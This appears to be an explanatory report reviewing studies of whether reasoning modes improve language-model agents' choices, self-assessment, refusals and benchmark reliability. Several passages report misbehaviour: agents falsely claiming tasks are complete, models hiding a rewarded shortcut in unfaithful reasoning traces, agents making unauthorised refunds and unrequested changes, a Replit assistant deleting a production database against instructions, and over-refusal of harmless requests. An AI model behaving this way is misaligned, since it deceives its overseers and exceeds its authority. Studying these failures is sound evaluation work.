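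The test is also narrow. It used three basic pairs of gambles and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. The analysis dropped any response without a valid choice, so it may have excluded cases where a reasoning model reached the limit before it answered. An operator who can't afford a large loss may reasonably prefer a safer option to the one with the highest expected payoff, but no reasonable attitude to risk depends on which option is listed first.

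*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found no such advantage for thinking. It measured how much framing a choice as a gain or a loss shifted models' decisions in scenarios about sport, careers and business. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 with thinking behaved differently from each other, and neither was consistently less susceptible to framing than the models without thinking. Claude 4 is a hybrid model with both modes, and in a scenario about a business merger its framing effect was +0.08 without thinking and −0.24 with it. Both effects are small compared with those in the championship scenario, where every model's effect was at least +1.4. Thinking may help more with explicit gambles because the model can multiply out the odds in its trace, while a career decision involves less calculation.

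When a decision has explicit rules, there may be little framing effect for thinking to remove. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), Chun and Elkins added emotional stories to loan applications, grade appeals and medical triage cases. One applicant had a credit score of 672 where the rule required 680, so a story of hardship should not have changed the refusal. Across eight models, such stories changed the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. A smaller test of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, found a change of −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.3 to +6.5. These models failed to give a usable answer in 17.9% of cases, compared with 4.1% in the main test. Because the two tests used different models, comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of thinking, but the results give no sign that reasoning models are easier to sway.

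### Reasoning before or after a moral choice

Moral dilemmas have no agreed payoffs, but researchers can still test whether a choice depends on something irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. They asked models either to reason before deciding or to decide and then give their reasons.

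For dilemmas with groups of unequal size, they scored choices from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group). A judge model also sorted the stated reasons into those about outcomes (such as the number of lives saved) and those about duties or rules (such as treating everyone equally). The balance of reasons is the share about outcomes minus the share about duties or rules.

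| Order | Saving the larger group | Balance of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then give reasons | 0.641 | +0.230 |
| Reason, then decide | 0.792 | +0.052 |

The models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before deciding than when they decided first and explained afterwards, yet the reasons they gave before deciding put less weight on outcomes. Reasons given afterwards also correlated less strongly with the choices. An operator who asks an agent to explain an action it has already taken may therefore get an explanation that had little to do with the choice.

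Most of this effect seems to come from reasoning before the choice, whether or not the model does it in a separate trace. Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models prompted to reason step by step. Two of the pairs used the same weights, with thinking switched on or off. Turning thinking on raised the score for saving the larger group from 0.95 to 1.00 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.92 to 0.94 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models' stated reasons changed more, shifting about 0.2 towards outcomes in each model. A distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the original, but this is weaker evidence about thinking because distillation also changes the weights.

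Saving the larger group may not always be the right choice, so a higher score doesn't prove that the reasoning variant has better moral judgment. The result does show that an instruction about when to explain its choice can change what an instruct variant chooses.

### Less cooperation in economic games

Other players add a further difficulty, because a choice can be sound for one agent and bad for the group. In a *public goods game*, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and splits it equally:

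- If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points.
- If everyone keeps their points, each ends with 100.
- If three contribute and one does not, the contributors end with 150 and the free-rider with 250.

A player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 from that contribution. In a single round, a player who keeps the 100 therefore ends up with 50 more points whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

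In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran this game and five others with four pairs of models, 100 times each. In the *dictator game*, a player chooses how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each keep their points or give them to the other, and the game doubles any gift. Arrows in the table point from the non-reasoning to the reasoning model or mode.

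| Models | Same weights? | Average share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Yes | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | No | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | No | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | No | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |

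Cooperation fell in every comparison. It collapsed in the GPT and Gemini pairs but not between Claude's two modes, which share the same weights, so differences in training may explain much of the collapse. Another possibility is that shared training made Claude's two modes alike, as happened with hybrid models on mathematics problems. In games about punishing unfair players, the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less, while the results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed.

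Li and Shirado also held the weights fixed by prompting GPT-4o to reason before it chose. With 15 reasoning steps, its rate of contributing in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which favours keeping the points. The step-by-step condition also required a JSON answer, unlike the ordinary one. So written reasoning can sharply reduce cooperation in a fixed model, but the size of this drop is a poor guide to the effect of turning on a model's thinking mode.

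Ordinary post-training can also reduce cooperation, which is another problem for comparisons between separate checkpoints. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared base, fine-tuned and further-trained checkpoints from seven model families in 200-round games. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma where giving did the most good, the base models cooperated in 54.3% of decisions, the fine-tuned models in 15.9% and the further-trained models in 11.7%.

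### More reasoning can also raise cooperation

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the comparison in a 15-round public goods game in which seven players could pay to reward or punish one another. On average, the four traditional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 out of 20 tokens, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. The two groups contain different models, but the researchers also ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

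| o3-mini effort | Average contribution | Total payoff | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 660 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 644 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.57 | 554 | 0.88 |

Cooperation rose with effort, the opposite of what "calculated greed" would predict, but payoffs fell. Punishment probably explains part of the lower payoffs, since each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so the trend is only suggestive.

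The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter as much as whether it reasons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Seeing more history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two past rounds visible and 20.6% with 80. The decline was often smaller when the researchers stopped asking models to write out their reasoning.

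They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points, depending on the game. Because 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. Still, the experiment shows that a model can reason in writing and sustain cooperation.

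### What is good for the agent and for the group

Whether lower cooperation is a fault depends on whose interests the agent serves. An agent that buys supplies for one company is supposed to get a good price, and unconditional generosity would let other parties exploit it. But if one operator runs all the agents, the operator gains nothing when one agent earns points at another's expense.

In Li and Shirado's repeated games, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they played in the same group, because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall. After ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. The models also influenced each other. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the group's overall cooperation rate ended below 50%.

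Reasoning doesn't lead every model to the same strategy with others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that shared an objective and could help each other without any loss to themselves, so withholding help benefited nobody. In 39.3% of its private thoughts, o3 reasoned explicitly about withholding help, often to gain bargaining power. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, never did.

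Newer reasoning models also seem better at recognising when cooperation serves their own interests. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with three older non-reasoning models. In one test, a *harmony game*, cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, often because they tried to match an uncooperative partner.

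The two groups differ in more than thinking, and the newer models still did better when the researchers reduced their thinking budgets, so the improvement probably comes partly from training. De Melo and colleagues call for a test that switches thinking on and off in one fixed model.

The newer models also differed from one another in the last round of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Against a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a similar split among 25 models in ten-round games: some mostly cooperated to the end, some built up trust and then defected, and some rarely cooperated. An opponent who knows which model an agent runs on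 could anticipate a last-round defection and defect one round earlier, so an operator should test the specific model in the kind of negotiation it will face.

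## Does thinking make an agent a better judge of its own work and of what it reads?

When nobody checks its steps, even an agent that usually chooses well has to recognise the cases it will get wrong, stop, and hand them to a person. It also has to judge the claims and requests it reads. In comparisons on the same weights, turning thinking on has not made models reliably better at either, although a thinking trace gives them room to do both.

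### Knowing which cases to hand over

Suppose an operator gives 100 refund requests to each of two agents and has time to check 20 of each agent's decisions. Each agent handles 80 requests correctly.

- Agent X states 80% confidence on every request. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate, and a random check of 20 decisions finds about 4 of the 20 mistakes.
- Agent Y states 99% confidence on 80 requests and 90% on the other 20. It gets 76 of the 80 right but only 4 of the 20. It is badly overconfident, yet checking the 20 less confident decisions finds 16 mistakes.

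The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, on which the Brier score is based, is 0.16 for agent X and 0.17 for agent Y, so an operator who compared only Brier scores would miss the difference between the agents. The *AUROC* measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for agent X and about 0.88 for agent Y. Calibration matters more when the operator uses a fixed threshold. For example, a rule that lets an agent act alone at 90% confidence would let through all 20 of agent Y's mistakes.

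There is little direct evidence on whether thinking makes an agent a better judge of its own work or of what it reads. The reasoning models in the Princeton study were not significantly more predictable on GAIA. Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning variants matched their confidence to the strength of their arguments no more often than instruct variants did.

### Guessing instead of declining

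More data exist on a simpler kind of self-knowledge, whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent testing firm, includes a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 40.

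GPT-6 Astra allows a comparison within one model, but only between two neighbouring effort levels. In September 2026, its net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the test, was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. That difference is too small to mean much, and the net score could hide offsetting changes in accuracy and guessing. The comparison also leaves out the step from low to medium effort, where extra thinking helps the model most. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists its scores on the firm's overall index as 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at both of the next two levels and 57 at maximum.

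A model's generation seems to affect how often it hallucinates far more than its effort setting does. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Even at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely declined questions it couldn't answer, so a long reasoning trace evidently isn't enough to make a model admit when it doesn't know.

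Models can have low rates with or without thinking. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort, and MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had 1% on the earlier version. The two models come from different families. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful. The test also measures recall, and an agent with a search tool could look up many of the facts.

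### Reporting progress during a task

Some scaffolds rely on the agent's own reports to decide whether a task should continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested how accurate such reports are in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, they required the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming one of four stages, from gathering information to completed. A program replayed each conversation to work out the correct tag.

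GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, neither of which returned any reasoning, named the right stage in over 90% of messages before they acted, about 88% after they finished, and only 6–12% in the middle of a task. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong but correctly formatted tags named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked an unfinished task as complete. In a related test where the agent worked without a customer, one run ended with a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200.

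Some newer models have the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage in every mid-task message but in only 48% of messages after completion, when it tended to report that work remained. These figures exclude the effect of a formatting error in which the model wrapped its tags in JSON. The study's strict parser rejected every tag, so a scaffold using that parser would have received no valid reports.

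These results don't divide simply by whether the model was thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned on 64% of its calls and still did badly mid-task, while Claude Opus 5 got at least 74% of its mid-task tags right with reasoning off. This comparison is weak because the models differ in other ways too.

For a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote 12 short tasks with scripted histories and ran them with thinking on and off in four models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In one task, the agent has to move a meeting and then notify the participants. If it has moved the meeting but not yet notified them, it should report that the task is still under way.

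All four gave correct reports 52 to 88 percentage points less often during the task than at the end. Turning thinking on changed the rate during the task by −12.5 to +7.5 points, so at best it closed a small part of the gap.

Thinking changed how the agents failed. In one model, the share of missing reports fell from 36.9% to 20.6%, but the share of cases where the agent called a tool instead of reporting rose from 21.4% to 39.7%. Thinking also made one model 12.3 percentage points more likely to send a report when none was due.

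Another experiment suggests why thinking helped so little. Telling the models which stage the task had reached barely narrowed the gap, so in these scripted tasks they mainly failed at delivering the report. Thinking would be more likely to help a model work out the stage. The traces were also short, averaging 114 to 218 characters, or a sentence or two. Longer reasoning might help more in a real task, where the agent has to infer its progress from a long history.

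An agent's report of whether it has finished can also change even when its progress is the same. The researchers removed a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%. In separate full runs, a set-up that relied on the agents' reports had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than one that stopped when the agent made no tool call. Where a scaffold can read the state of the task directly, for example from a database, doing so is safer than relying on either variant's report.

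### Noticing an impossible number

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice flawed evidence from other people. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate, and then gave its own estimate. In some versions, one source, an analyst, described a sound method but reported impossible statistics.

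For example, the analyst reported 75% retention among 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard formula gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, and the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow.

When Pradhan and Goley showed models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim under that prompt, so part of their success reflects a readiness to find fault. In the discussion, they relied on the analyst nearly as much as when the statistics were valid. The researchers measured reliance as

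(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A value of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it followed the analyst.

Four of the models can run with thinking on or off. The researchers report that, for all four in both modes, reliance on the analyst differed by at most 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics. The table shows how much more the models relied on the analyst when the message included a sound method and valid statistics than when it gave only a figure.

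| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.48 | +0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.35 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.11 | +0.24 |

Thinking made three of the models more responsive to a well-described analysis, with the largest effect in Qwen3-32B. Extra trust is reasonable when the analysis is sound, but thinking did not make the models better at withholding it when the numbers were impossible.

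These averages probably overstate the blind spot. They combine three subjects, and in marketing the flaw is so technical that the models found it at most 23% of the time even when they reviewed the claim alone. In the retention example, with thinking on, the analyst had no more influence over Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with impossible statistics than with none. Both models seem to have ignored the bad numbers but still trusted the analyst. In another experiment from the same work, Sonnet 4.5's reliance was 0.64 with impossible statistics and 0.72 with valid ones, a difference of 0.08, which is larger than the earlier 0.03. The comparison of the two modes pools all three subjects, so it could hide a benefit of thinking where the flaw is obvious.

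The traces show that models often accept an analysis even after noticing a flaw in it. In the retention example, models questioned the impossible statistics in 12–29% of their traces, but endorsed the analyst anyway in 48–77% of those. Sonnet 4.5 called one interval "suspicious" and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

An explicit instruction to check the numbers helped some models. It lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's reliance about equally in both cases, by 0.15 and 0.17. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, which fits the Sonnet results better than the Opus results.

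### Refusing the right requests

Thinking had mixed effects on whether agents followed planted instructions, and its effect on whether they refuse openly harmful requests is no more dependable. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They generated 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labelled each set of 32 by whether most of the responses were refusals.

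Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70–97% of prompts got the same label with and without thinking. Where thinking changed the label, it mostly reduced one kind of error and increased the other. With thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Only Qwen3-8B has a built-in switch for turning thinking off, so removing the trace may have put the other three models in a state that their training did not cover.

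The model seems to have largely decided whether to refuse before the trace begins. A simple classifier using the model's internal state at the first token of the trace could predict whether the final response would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Once the model had written 20% of its trace, repeated continuations rarely reached different decisions. The outcome was still largely open at a similar point in Jia and colleagues' banking experiment, but they had selected situations where runs disagreed. Many harmful requests are easy to recognise, and deciding early on those isn't a fault.

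Prompting a model to think about safety didn't remove the trade-off either. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert safety reminders into the reasoning trace. With these methods, Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with 31% to 38% of harmful requests, down from 71%, but it refused 44% to 49% of harmless ones, up from 21%. The tests used single prompts without tools, so an agent that can investigate a request before acting might do better.

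### The trace as a record of the decision

Even when thinking doesn't improve a judgment, it leaves a trace that a reviewer can read. An instruct variant can explain its actions afterwards, but Samway and colleagues' work on moral dilemmas suggests that such explanations may have little to do with the choice. A trace's value depends on its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what led to the decision.

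*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. Anthropic reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning models were still more faithful than non-reasoning ones, so the reasoning variant keeps some advantage as a source of evidence. Unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average, so a long trace was no more trustworthy than a short one.

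In another of the study's experiments, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers if they matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. An agent that has learned to pass a check by a shortcut could leave a reasoning trace that looks like honest work.

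Multiple-choice questions may make traces look less faithful than they are on harder work. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it usually has to use the trace to do a long calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions did not require a trace. Newer studies by Boppana and colleagues (2026) and Cox and colleagues (2026), which Ri and colleagues cite, fit this explanation. On easy questions, a model's final answer is often predictable from its internal state at the start of the trace, but much less so on hard ones. However, Anthropic found that traces were on average less faithful on its harder questions. Further training on hard mathematics and coding problems raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

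Traces can also include deliberation that has no effect. In Ri and colleagues' experiment, 15–34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The researchers generated 100 final responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. In 71–92% of cases, the switch made no statistically significant difference to the chance of refusal. When it did make a difference, the change was nearly always in the direction the text implied. A doubt in a trace is therefore a good reason to inspect the action that followed, but it doesn't show that the agent took the doubt into account.

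## What do benchmark scores leave out?

Before operators have traces to read, their main evidence about a model is often its benchmark score, an average that may come from a single run of each task. The score doesn't show whether repeated runs disagree, or whether reasoning helped the model pass some tasks but made it fail as many others. An agent can also lose points because the answer key is wrong, or gain them despite leaving errors in a database. For an agent that works unattended, these problems can matter more than a few points of average success.

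### Easy questions, every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it gets every variant right in every run, and the share of families it passes is its *family pass^4*.

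The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 100% when the score allowed several attempts. Their family pass^4, which counts a whole family as failed if any run of any variant gives a wrong answer, averaged only 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%). *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, as failing nearly 8% of the time. That is misleading, because the model answers far fewer than 8% of the questions wrongly.

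The errors may also be fairly concentrated. If passing a family takes 16 correct answers (four runs of four variants), a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only about 61% of families (0.97^16). A score of 85.8% would mean the mistakes cluster in a minority of families, which makes them easier for an operator to find and avoid.

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts.

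Extra reasoning at the time of answering helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists misjudged positions, directions and paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%) among the visual errors. If a model misreads a picture, its reasoning starts from a false premise. An agent that reads a screen may therefore gain less from extra reasoning than one that works with text.

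*Humanity's First Exam* can't confirm this for agents, because it tests single answers without tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) comes closer, since it gives agents code execution and image-inspection tools for 161 questions about scientific images and runs each question three times. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 questions right in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, though Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. These models come from different families, so the result is weak evidence about thinking, but it shows that inspecting an image more often doesn't guarantee a better reading of it.

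### Runs that look finished

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* introduces ThinkingBox with the example of a support agent that looks up a hotel booking and tells the guest it has added their request for a quiet room, but leaves the field for special requests empty. ThinkingBox is a test environment with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the task should have produced, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the run.

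Microsoft's follow-up paper, *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, shows that a failed run can look successful in its transcript. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed the database check. In 67% of those failures, the agent had changed something, received no error from its last tool call, and ended with a message indicating that it had finished. In 43% of the failures the agent made an unrequested change, and in 25% it left out a required one. A benchmark that checked only for valid tool calls and plausible final messages would have passed many of these runs.

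Each model attempted every task 20 times, so the results also show how far average success and repeatable success can diverge.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | – | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |
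| Qwen3.8-27B after extra training | 60.8% | 446 | 107 |

GPT-5.4's average success rate is 7 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but there are 103 fewer tasks that it passes on every run. An operator who chose by average success would pick the worse agent for unattended work. Even passing all 20 runs of a task is limited evidence of reliability, since an agent with a true success rate of 86% would do so about 5% of the time.

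Neither of Microsoft's posts compares thinking on with thinking off. In the accompanying paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran the models they reached through Microsoft's cloud service at medium reasoning effort, except Mistral-Large-3, which ran without reasoning and came last, at 4.7%. Because that is one model from a different family, its score is almost no evidence of the effect of thinking. The cloud models were also limited to 4,096 tokens per response, which could handicap a reasoning variant if someone used the same settings to compare modes.

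On average, 80% of a model's failed runs involved a tool error, a failed precondition or an empty search from which the agent didn't recover. A reasoning variant's self-correction might help with these failures. But training alone can also make a large difference, as the last row of the table shows. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on separate tasks, using the database check as the reward. The number of tasks it passed every time nearly tripled, while the number it passed at least once fell slightly.

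On 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the check doesn't cover the agent's final message, so an agent that does the work but misreports it still passes. Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated user, another language model whose wording changes each time. In an audit of 19,390 of the simulated user's messages, two judge models labelled 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the labels they checked.

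A pass^20 score also depends on how it is calculated. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3 in their abstract, while Microsoft's count of 68 tasks amounts to 13.4%. The two figures may use different estimators. A task passed in 19 of 20 runs adds nothing to a count of tasks passed in every run, but it adds 0.95^20, or 0.36, if the researcher raises the observed success rate to the 20th power.

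### When the answer key is wrong

Checking the final state of a task gives a reliable score only if the answer key is correct. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks out of their main results because of errors that included wrong answer keys.

A worst case shows how much such errors could distort a score. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its runs on the 26 clean tasks. Suppose it had also handled the other 24 correctly, but a faulty key failed it every time. Its score on all 50 tasks would have been

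0.795 × 26/50 ≈ 41%

The agent's outcome consistency would have risen from 0.83 to 0.91, because the measure also counts repeated failure as consistent. Faulty answer keys can therefore make an agent look both less able and more consistent than it is. Removing the faulty tasks would reverse both effects, though the real changes would probably be smaller because an agent can still pass some of those tasks.

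Wrong answer keys also distort comparisons between variants. If both variants always fail the 24 faulty tasks, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.2. If the instruct variant makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, it earns a point that a more careful reasoning variant loses, and the ranking could reverse. Dropping the faulty tasks removes this bias but leaves very few tasks for comparing the variants.

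### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the instruct variant truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and the reasoning variant on 75%. A study with 80% *power* has an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If each variant attempts its own independent set of tasks once, the number of tasks per variant is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)^2

where p and q are the two success rates. Here that gives

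n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05^2 ≈ 1,250

The clean airline set has 26 tasks. By the same formula, a reasoning variant would need a success rate of about 97% to be reliably distinguished from an instruct variant with a success rate of 70%, though the formula is only approximate for so few tasks. With 507 tasks, the reasoning variant would need about 78%.

Giving both variants the same tasks helps, because only the tasks on which their results differ carry information about the gap. If D is the share of such tasks and d is the gap between the success rates,

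n = 7.84 × (D − d^2) / d^2

If the two variants' scores differ by 5 points and their results differ on 15% of tasks (D = 15%), the study needs about 460 tasks. If their results were unrelated, D would be 40% and the formula would again give 1,250 tasks. The benchmark has to be larger when switching on thinking turns more failures into successes and more successes into failures.

Repeating each task is a poor substitute for adding tasks. GPT-5.4 attempted each ThinkingBox task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts. If these were all independent, the standard error of its average score would be 0.47 points. Li and colleagues report 1.63 points, because 20 runs of one booking problem provide little information about others. Running each task once would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points. For GPT-6 Astra, which usually gets the same result each time, the 20 runs reduced the standard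 error only from about 2.2 to 2.0 points.

Repeated runs are still the only way to measure consistency. They also suit an operator whose agent will handle a small, fixed set of tasks and who doesn't need results on other tasks.

### Variation in cost and delay

An average success rate also leaves out the cost of each success. Microsoft calculated two costs for each model in ThinkingBox. The first is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. The second is the same total divided by the number of tasks the model passed all 20 times.

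Models rank differently on cost per successful run and cost per task passed every time. A successful run cost $0.127 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.291 with GPT-6 Astra, but each task passed every time cost $9.76 with Sol and $7.45 with Astra. With Qwen3.8-27B, a successful run cost only $0.177, but each task passed every time cost $24.36. Extra training lowered the second figure to $8.00, not counting the cost of the training. Thinking that raises the price of a run can therefore still save money if it makes the outcome more repeatable, but if it makes runs diverge, the operator pays more for less dependable work.

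These figures are averages, and an operator also has to plan for variation between runs. The Princeton study measures this with a resource score, e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose an instruct variant averages 20 seconds per run, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. Thinking adds an average of 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 30, and varies independently of the original 20. The total then averages 60 seconds with a standard deviation of about 30, so CV rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.60.

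The reasoning variant's completion time probably varies more from run to run, because its traces differ in length and grow when the model has to recover from a mistake. But thinking can also reduce the number of model calls, as it did for GPT-5.6-luna on Terminal-Bench, which leaves fewer chances for a delay. The net effect probably depends on the task, so a study should report the spread in completion times for both variants.

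When a task has a time limit, variation in delay can determine whether a run succeeds. If the limit is 90 seconds and delays are roughly bell-shaped, about 16% of the reasoning variant's runs in this example would time out, and practically none of the instruct variant's would. A benchmark that counts time-outs as ordinary failures would then lower the reasoning variant's score by up to 16 points for reasons unrelated to the quality of its decisions. Reasoning variants should therefore time out more often unless thinking saves enough steps to make up for the added delay.

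ThinkingBox records why each run ended, so researchers can separate runs that reached the turn limit from those the agent ended itself.

### How bad the errors are

Pass-or-fail scoring also treats very different mistakes alike. In one ThinkingBox task, a guest with a $1,450 booking wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 runs and refunded money. After its extra training it never did so, but one run still failed because it left a tag off a record. The database check scores both the unauthorised refund and the missing tag as zero.

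Severity weights like those in the Princeton study would separate the two. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a far worse case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Disasters like that are too rare for most benchmarks to measure. If an agent causes no serious harm in n independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, so finding no serious harm in any of them would rule out only rates above about 2.3%. Repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent, so the actual upper limit is higher. Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

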